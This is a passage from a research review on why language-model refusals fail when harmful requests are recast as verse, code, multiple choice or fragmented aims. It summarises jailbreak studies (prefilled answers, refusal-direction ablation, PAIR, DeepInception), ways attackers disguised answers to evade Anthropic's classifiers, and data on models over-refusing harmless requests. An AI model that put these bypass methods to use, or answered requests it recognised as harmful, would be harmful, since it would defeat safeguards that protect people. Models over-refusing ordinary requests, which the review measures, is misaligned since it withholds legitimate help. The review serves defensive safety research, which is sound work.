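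The markers also matter after the answer has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers partway through with the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Harmfulness was much easier to detect from the model's internal state at these markers than from its state at the words of the answer, and it became easier to detect as the answer went on. A model's internal state can therefore contain information about harm that the model does not act on.

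### The first words of the answer

Refusals also depend heavily on how an answer starts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96% of its answers opened with one of two stock phrases. They then took pretrained models without safety training and started their answers with the first words of a refusal. Pretraining had already taught these models how a text continues after a refusal, so the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% on Llama 2 and from 85% to between 1% and 14% on Gemma, depending on the words used.

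The researchers also measured where in an answer safety training changes a model's predictions. They took ready-made harmful answers and, at each position *k*, compared the probabilities that the safety-trained and pretrained models gave to the next token *v*:

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{trained}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v)}{p_{\text{pretrained}}(v)}$$

*D* is 0 when the two models agree exactly and increases the more they differ. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. In the restaurant example, safety training would make the assistant very unlikely to begin with "Simmer the stock", but if its answer already began with those words, it would continue almost as if it had never had that training. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

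They trace this to training. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is seldom trained to stop partway through a harmful answer.

This explanation fits forms that fill the start of the answer with something else, such as a brace, an option letter or the next line of a program. It explains less about verse, because the model can still open with a refusal. Something else must keep it from doing so, although the shallow effect of training may explain why it seldom stops later in the answer.

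Safety training does not have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training method on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of an answer.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

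If refusal simply followed harm, a model's internal activity might contain one signal for both. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, seemed at first to find something like this. They averaged a model's internal activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. With *r* as this direction scaled to length 1 and *x* as the activity at some point in the model, they could remove the direction:

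$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then answered many of them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. These results established that the direction controls refusal. But the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused, so the comparison could not show whether the direction represented harm or refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues later found whole families of directions that can control refusal, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including declining harmful requests and asking for missing information. The kinds had clearly different directions, but pushing the model along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in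 much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Many reasons for declining may therefore act through something like a single control.

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal in three small chat models by comparing the models' internal representations of requests at two positions. The representations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, and by whether the model refused it at the last marker before the answer.

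To test each signal, the researchers described a harmless request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Strengthening the harm signal changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request harmful. Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the reply at "No". The two signals push the reply in opposite directions in this test, so they can't be the same.

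Zhao and colleagues also used the harm signal to classify harmful prompts that a model had answered. They measured accuracy as the share of these prompts for which the model's internal state was closer to its state for harmful requests than to its state for harmless ones.

| Harmful prompts that the model answered | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an optimized nonsense string | 100% | 91% | 100% |
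| Inside a reusable jailbreak script | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Reworded to be persuasive | 42% | 65% | 75% |
| Plain request | 94% | 59% | 55% |

In most cells, the signal for harm was usually present, but the model answered anyway. These failures fit the claim that refusal is not tied closely enough to harm. Persuasive rewording worked differently on Llama 2, where the signal indicated a harmless request more often than not. In those cases, the model answered in line with its estimate of harm, but the estimate was wrong. Figures near 50% are weak evidence either way, because the researchers set the dividing line between harmful and harmless at zero without checking that it was the best one.

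None of these prompts was a poem, a program or a schema. The closest result for a change of format is in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, where Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with and without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused to pick a letter, even for questions they mostly refused without the options. The models also picked the correct letter about as often for those questions as for the rest.

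In Llama, when the question was open-ended, the probability of an opening refusal word rose gradually from about the 11th layer. When the same question came with answer options, that probability stayed near zero, and the probability of the correct letter jumped between the 15th and 18th layers. At the 11th layer, the model's activations were also closer to the refusal direction for the refused open-ended questions (a cosine similarity of about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction) than for the same questions with options (about 0.04, close to the level for harmless prompts).

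Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter. If picking a letter competes with refusing, this should bring refusals back. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Both probabilities moved as predicted, but the model still almost always chose a letter, so these heads account for only a small part of the missing refusals. The effect was even weaker in Qwen3-8B. A single letter also gives a user less than a full answer does, so it may be reasonable for a model to refuse somewhat less often when it only has to pick a letter.

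### Harm that the model has to infer

If refusals depend on harm, it shouldn't matter whether a prompt states a harmful aim or only implies it. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested this on 15 models with 100 AdvBench requests. One version included the full request in the text. For three others, a language model split the request into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. In the simplest of these, one fragment gave an action and another gave its target. In the hardest, the tested model had to infer an unstated idea that connected the fragments.

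Every version ended with the same neutral instruction to combine the information and describe the procedure. The researchers tested the text alone and hidden in book passages of up to 64,000 tokens. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. The table gives the ASR, averaged over the three fragmented versions.

| Model | Aim stated, short | Aim in fragments, short | Aim stated, long | Aim in fragments, long |
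|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 19% | 0% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 9% | 2% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 64% | 8% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 76% | 9% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 65% | 4% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 45% | 94% |
| All 15 models | 0% | 45% | 5% | 58% |

The final instruction was the same each time, so its wording can't explain the difference between stated and fragmented aims. Length can't explain it either, because the gap was already 45 points without any added text.

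Fu and colleagues also split harmless aims in the same way to check whether models could put the fragments together. The model gpt-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of these aims, so it was able to do the task. But this control can't show whether the model recognised the harmful aims as harmful.

gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning gives some evidence about whether refusal is tied to the surface of chat requests. The researchers sorted the model's responses by whether they were safe, missed the harm, or gave a warning and complied anyway. The passages in this analysis were 16,000 tokens long.

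| Reasoning effort | Safe | Missed the harm | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 73% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| High | 76% | 13% | 10% |

At low reasoning effort, most failures happened because the model didn't notice the harm, and more reasoning removed most of them. At medium effort, the model had noticed a problem in nearly half of the unsafe cases and answered anyway. These shares are approximate because written reasoning isn't a complete record of what happens inside a model.

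Fragments change more than the surface of a request. The model has to work out the aim, as it does with a cipher, and Fu and colleagues suggest that this extra work competes with checking for harm. That fits the low-effort results, in which gpt-oss-120b tended to give the most unsafe answers to the fragments that needed the most inference. The results are better evidence that refusal depends on harm being explicit than that it depends on chat style. A poem full of metaphors may raise the same difficulty, but an unfinished program that contains the whole request in plain words does not.

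### Five explanations compared

Researchers have proposed or implied at least five reasons why a change of form weakens refusal. They differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | Prediction | Results that fit | Results that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training lacked the form | Examples of refusals in that form will protect against new requests in it | Training on 500 harmful code prompts cut the ASR on new ones from 90% to 62% | Rarer programming languages were not consistently more effective |
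| The model is completing a task | Refusal weakens as the task becomes more fixed, even if the harm is obvious | Models completed openly malicious programs and chose among harmful options | Poems set no fixed format for the answer, yet many models answered them |
| Trigger words are missing | Restoring explicit words restores refusal, and harmless requests with those words get refused | Explicit words apparently made poems safer, and models refused many XSTest questions | Specifications and document templates worked with explicit words in place |
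| The meaning is ambiguous | The model's signal for harm weakens, and a careful reader would also hesitate | Persuasive rewording weakened the signal on some models | The signal often stayed strong when a model answered |
| An external filter misses the form | The gap disappears when the model runs without a filter | GPT-4o's refusals of plain requests looked like a filter's | Open models such as Qwen3-14B show large gaps on their own |

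External filters can explain only part of the evidence, because researchers usually run open models without them. Filters may still matter for commercial products. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the separate safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught at most 18% of the persuasive prompts that got past the three chat models.

The absence of trigger words seems important to how verse and indirect prose get past refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* shows how safety training could create such triggers. The researchers trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. For each version, they chose one word, such as "steal", and added a stock refusal sentence only to answers to requests containing that word. The other answers gave only reasons for refusing. They tested each version on 50 harmless questions for each word. Each version complied with questions containing its chosen word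 less often than a version trained without any stock refusals, by 6 to 24 points.

The largest drop, for "money", is misleading. Compliance on the money questions fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word and to 42% when the researchers chose any of the other words, so only about 6 of the 24 points were specific to "money". The drops for "shoot" (16 points) and "steal" (12 points) are clearer evidence of a learned trigger, because the other versions complied with those questions about as often as the original did, or more often.

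The trigger-word explanation can't account for cases where the request names the harm openly. The task-completion explanation fits those cases better, and the experiment with attention heads gives it some support. But it could be applied to almost any request, since almost any request sets some task. To be testable, it has to predict which tasks weaken refusal most, for example those that leave the fewest ways to decline.

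A gap in training is the hardest explanation to test from outside, because the largest companies keep their training sets private. Even the successful trial with code prompts doesn't settle the question, because new examples could teach a model either to recognise harm in code or to stop coding tasks whose harm it already recognised. Measuring the signal for harm before and after such training would help distinguish the two.

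Unlike the other explanations, ambiguity doesn't always mean that the model made a mistake. If a poem could equally be about a bakery or an explosive, answering it as if it were about a bakery may be reasonable. Ambiguity is a much less plausible explanation for answers to multiple-choice questions whose options are all plainly harmful.

These causes can act together. For example, if the half-written soup function calls the soup "item 7", the prompt lacks the usual trigger words and also sets an unfamiliar task. A single ASR for code can't show how much each cause contributed.

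### Models that refuse across several forms

Some models kept refusing even when the form of a request changed greatly, which would be surprising if safety training could only teach models to refuse requests that look like ordinary chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all of the machine-written poems, and GPT-5.2 resisted more than three quarters of the fragmented requests even in the longest texts.

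*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models with 56 jailbreak techniques. The safest were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers credit their safety to reasoning built into the models. Fu and colleagues similarly found that more reasoning effort made gpt-oss safer.

A model that responds safely to requests in some forms may not do so in others. The same gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe answers to most of the hand-written poems and tales, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to a third of the tales.

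A model that refuses harmful poems may have learned to recognise harm in any form, may have been trained on harmful poems, or may refuse odd-looking prompts in general. Testing it on harmless poems would check the third explanation. Testing it on harmful requests in forms too new to be in any training set would help separate the first two. The published tests of verse include neither control.

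## Training and filtering that hold across forms

Developers can try to close these gaps by changing a model's training or by adding a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. Both remedies can miss harmful requests in a form nobody prepared for and block harmless requests because of their form. An attack success rate (ASR) counts only the misses, so judging a remedy also requires measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

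### Safety examples in more styles

If safety training has no examples in a particular form, developers can add refusals written in that form. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Style Breaks Safety*, using models fine-tuned for a particular kind of writing, as a law firm might fine-tune one to draft contracts.

Such training can weaken refusal even when all the examples are harmless. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless instructions in one of six styles, set by phrases such as "Write a poem to" or "Write a code function to". The model then gave harmful answers more often to harmful requests in the same style. In a smaller experiment with lists, it did so even when the harmful requests asked for a list in different words. The model had apparently learned to comply with requests for lists in general, not just those that used the training phrase.

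Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples in the same style to the 10,000 instructions. The table shows the percentage-point change in the model's ASR on harmful requests in the style it was trained on.

| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
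| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the style lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more than mixing styles did in every row, by an extra 27 points for Shakespearean English and an extra 18 for both legal documents and poems. Xiao and colleagues also tested a method from Qi and colleagues that limits how much further training can change the first tokens of an answer. With this method, this model's ASR never rose by more than 0.6 points, but the model improved less at writing poems.

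SafeStyle improved the model's answers to harmless instructions in the new styles about as much as training without safety examples did. This is some evidence against over-refusal, because a model that refused ordinary requests for poems would do badly. But the test could miss refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, because few ordinary instructions sound that way.

Unlike the experiments with verse, Xiao and colleagues write their harmful requests in prose and ask for an answer in verse, so the harmful words stay in plain view. Their code requests likewise ask for a function instead of supplying an unfinished program. In a separate test of 50 harmful aims on 36 models, asking for a poem raised the ASR by 10 points on average, and asking for code raised it by 3.5. SafeStyle's success against these requests does not show that it would work against a request disguised by metaphor.

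### Harmless examples in the same form

Adding refusals to the training data can teach a model to refuse a format even when the request is harmless. Chen and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions, and it then refused harmless ones as well. They started again with 210 harmful and 210 harmless questions in the same format, and tested the resulting model on 60 new questions of each kind.

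| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions answered (ASR) | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless questions refused | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless questions answered correctly | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Without harmless poems in its training set, the restaurant assistant could learn to refuse every poem. Suppose the developers add 200 poems asking for the soup recipe, each with a refusal, and no other poems. These examples fit both "never reveal the recipe" and "never answer a poem". An assistant that learned the second rule would have an ASR of 0% for recipe requests in verse, but it would also turn away a customer who asks in rhyme when the kitchen closes. Harmless poems with answers in the training set contradict that rule, and testing with harmless poems shows whether the assistant learned it anyway.

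The multiple-choice trial had only 60 questions, so even with no failures, the true attack success rate could be about 5%. Chen and colleagues trained one model and tested it only on the format used in training. If the harmless questions were about ordinary subjects, the model could also have passed by refusing any multiple-choice question that contained alarming words.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, used a harder kind of harmless example. One model rewrote prompts to sound riskier until a safety classifier flagged them, while another checked that they were still harmless. The researchers combined 1,200 of these prompts with 1,200 harmful ones. The table compares this set with an equally large random sample of harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, a public set, and with all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak, which contains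 both harmful and harmless prompts. The rates are averages over several benchmarks.

| Model | Training set | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,400, half look-alikes | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,400, all harmful | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,400, half look-alikes | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,400, all harmful | 5.1% | 35.4% |
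| Qwen3.5-9B | WildJailbreak | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Compared with the all-harmful set, the set with look-alikes roughly halved over-refusal but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe answers. Li and colleagues rank the set with look-alikes first because their overall score gives both errors equal weight. A developer worried mainly about weapons might reasonably prefer the all-harmful set. If Li and colleagues had reported only unsafe answers, the all-harmful set would have looked better on both models.

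### Whether training on one form protects another

Developers can't write safety examples for every form, so the value of such training depends on how well it carries over to other forms. SafeStyle's results suggest that it carries over partly. On Llama 3.1 8B, safety examples in mixed styles prevented more than half of the rise in attack success rate for poems and all of it for code. On Qwen2.5-3B, they only reduced the rise for legal documents from 70.5 to 44.5 points, while examples in the legal style prevented it entirely.

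Xiao and colleagues also trained Llama on news stories or legal documents and measured its average ASR across all six styles. They report that SafeStyle gave the best protection, including in styles absent from training. This is weak evidence that SafeStyle is better, because the average includes the style the model was trained on. Safety examples in mixed styles had also brought the average about a point below its original level, which left little to improve.

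Protection against elaborate prompts doesn't always extend to simple ones. Li and colleagues corrected their selection method for length because it tended to favour long prompts, many of them jailbreaks. Without the correction, the trained model did better against jailbreaks but worse on simple harmful questions.

The experiment with a Python grammar gave mixed results too. Training on refusals in prose greatly reduced the attack success rate under the grammar for Qwen2.5-7B but barely changed it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A clearer test would leave one form out of training. Researchers could train a model on harmful and harmless requests written as code and as multiple-choice questions, then test it on harmful and harmless poems.

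### Training a model to state what a request is for

A more general remedy is to have the model work out what the user is asking for before it answers. For example, an assistant that reads a poem about a golden pool might first write "The customer wants the recipe for the house soup". This restates the unfamiliar request in a form the assistant can already refuse.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to do this:

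1. They took 100 disguised harmful prompts and the plain request behind each one.
2. Another model, which saw both versions, wrote a short statement of the disguised prompt's intent, followed by a safe answer.
3. The researchers added five times as many harmless instructions, also with statements of intent. None of the statements explicitly labelled a request as harmful or harmless, because a wrong label could cause a refusal.
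4. They trained the model to write the statement and then the answer.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests for three attacks. PAIR rewrites the request repeatedly, DeepInception places it inside nested fictional scenes, and prefilling supplies the opening of the model's answer. OpenAI's service does not allow prefilling.

| Model | Training | PAIR | DeepInception | Supplied opening |
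|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 88% | 49% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | More plain refusals | 98% | 37% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements of intent | 19% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 99% | 63% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More plain refusals | 100% | 5% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Statements of intent | 22% | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Original | 98% | 86% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | More plain refusals | 96% | 69% | – |
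| GPT-4.1 mini | Statements of intent | 40% | 0% | – |

Training on more examples of refusing plain requests did nothing against PAIR, while training on the statements of intent reduced its success on all three models. A stronger attack, allowed up to 200 tries, still succeeded on 49% of the requests to Qwen. Instructing a model to analyse the intent, without any training, worked less well. PAIR succeeded on 32% of the requests to Llama and 89% of those to Qwen, and the models' analyses often missed the hidden harm.

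Over-refusal also fell, at least on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. Yeo and colleagues gave both models 250 harmless questions from XSTest, and both refused fewer of them after training on intent than before. Training on additional plain refusals made over-refusal substantially worse. But the researchers counted refusals by phrase matching, which can miss some.

Another experiment helps distinguish models that fail to recognise harm from models that recognise it and answer anyway. Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had worked on the original models and added the statements of intent that the retrained models had written. GPT-4.1 mini then refused nearly all of them, and the attack success rate also fell substantially on Llama. These two models had apparently failed to recognise what many of the prompts were for. The statements helped Qwen much less, so it often answered even when the prompt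 stated its purpose.

None of the attacks used code, a schema or verse. The method seems promising for verse, where the model can write freely before answering. It fits less well with constrained decoding, because a schema without a field for a statement of intent prevents the model from writing one. A developer could add such a field, along with a value that lets the model decline.

OpenAI's training on written policies, which Yuan and colleagues describe, also makes the model think before it answers, about both rules and intent. The evidence on whether reasoning improves safety is mixed. More reasoning made gpt-oss-20b safer with fragmented requests but raised Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on one kind of multiple-choice prompt. Chen and colleagues conclude that models also need training in how to refuse within a structured task. Training on policies needs harmless examples too. STAR-1,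 a public set of policy-based reasoning that Li and colleagues list, has about 1,000 safety examples but no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### How refusals are worded in training

The wording of the refusals affects what a model learns from them. Besides its tests of single trigger words, *Refuse without Refusal* compares six kinds of training answer to the same harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct (another set of harmful requests) and XSTest.

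| Training answer to a harmful request | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 2% | 4% | 44% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then a reason | 2% | 2% | 55% |
| A reason, then a stock refusal | 2% | 4% | 60% |
| A reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| A reason that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% |

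The most surprising result is in the second row, where a friendly opening with no word of refusal caused almost as much over-refusal as the stock sentence. A predictable opening is apparently enough to make the model associate this kind of answer with superficial features of the request. Varying the opening or moving the refusal to the end weakened the effect, and leaving it out weakened the effect further.

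The researchers also looked at which word in a harmless question most affected the model's certainty about the first token of its answer. That word was an alarming one in 48 of 79 XSTest questions after training with the stock refusal, and in none after training with reasons alone.

The gain in helpfulness came with a small loss of safety. On Mistral 7B, reasons that named the action raised the share of XSTest questions answered from 49% to 83%, but also raised the share of MaliciousInstruct requests answered from 0% to 8%.

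The models became less sensitive to alarming words but not much better at resisting disguised requests. On four further sets of harmful prompts, some of them jailbreaks, Llama complied with 21% on average after training with stock refusals and reasons, and with 20% after training with reasons alone. For Mistral, the figures were 16% and 15%. Removing the stock refusals mainly reduces over-refusal. The experiments did not test code or verse separately, so any benefit against those forms is a guess.

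### Checking the answer as well as the request

A classifier that reads only the request has the same difficulty as the model, because a poem or an unfinished program may look nothing like the harmful requests it was trained on. A classifier that reads the answer can avoid this problem. If a customer asks for the soup recipe in verse and the assistant replies with ingredients and steps, the classifier only has to recognise a recipe. Many changes of form still leave the answer in readable language. CodeAttack, for example, requests a list of steps.

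*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic system that checks both requests and answers. The researchers start with a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests and answers on these subjects. To vary the training data, the researchers translate and paraphrase these texts and put them into known jailbreaks.

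The output classifier estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can stop the answer partway through. The permitted list serves the same purpose as the harmless multiple-choice questions, since it shows the classifier which chemistry requests to let through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But this version also refused many harmless requests.

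A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic, and it needed 23.7% more computation. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the earlier version, not the one with this low rate of over-refusal.

### Answers that hide their meaning

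An output classifier loses its advantage if the answer is disguised too. Suppose the customer tells the assistant to call the stock "the river" and the saffron "sunlight". The reply "warm the river, then add sunlight" looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had used such substitutions, metaphors and riddles against Anthropic's earlier system. Others scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as the functions of a program, and had the model put them together. Some encodings, such as Base64, are less of a problem because a classifier can read them without seeing the request.

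Their solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. In the soup example, it would have the customer's definitions and could recognise the recipe. Similarly, an answer of "B" to a multiple-choice question means nothing without the options. When a schema carries part of the request, the classifier would need to read the schema as well.

People attacking the old system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, and those attacking the exchange classifier found 2 in 226,000. The rate per query fell by about half, but the counts are so small that this could be chance. If both systems were equally weak, two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses would turn up in the newer one about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model than the old system to read answers, so the extra context may not explain the whole difference.

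Disguising an answer often makes it less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues used harmless, graduate-level science questions to test two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The gap between the attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller one in front of it. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute and passes on about 10% of exchanges. Together, the two use an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the large one on every exchange. The small classifier can flag exchanges liberally because a flag only sends an exchange to the large classifier and doesn't refuse it.

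The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe on the model's own internal activity. This could be especially useful against changes of form, because models' signals for harm are sometimes strong even when they answer. The probe gives each token a score *z*, and training averages the scores over the last *M* tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

One alarming word therefore has less influence than a passage that is harmful throughout.

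In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got this system to answer all eight test questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That rate is reassuring for most users, but it is a poor guide to how often the system flags people who ask legitimate questions close to the forbidden subjects, such as chemistry students. Experts outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks that worked across the questions on the preceding version, which had two classifiers but no probe. They needed considerable effort and automated tools to do so.

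### What the published tests cover

Anthropic's results with human attackers combine many kinds of attack, so they don't give separate success rates for code, schemas or verse. They also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they can't show whether the classifiers would stop a request in verse for help invading someone's privacy, the subject on which verse was most effective.

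According to Galisai and colleagues, leading benchmarks mostly contain harmful requests with little disguise. They warn that high refusal rates on these requests may persuade developers that single-message attacks are no longer a serious threat. MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark does include wrappers and schemas, but it doesn't isolate their effect. Bisconti and colleagues, working outside MLCommons, ran the large test of its requests in verse.

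Xiao and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report results for each harmful aim both alone and in several styles. They tried this with 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks by removing phrases such as "create a list of". On 32 of 36 models, attacks succeeded more often with the phrase than without it. However, removing the phrase can leave something that is hardly a request. A model given only "soup ingredients" instead of "create a list of soup ingredients" might make a general remark about soup. A plain question would be a fairer baseline.
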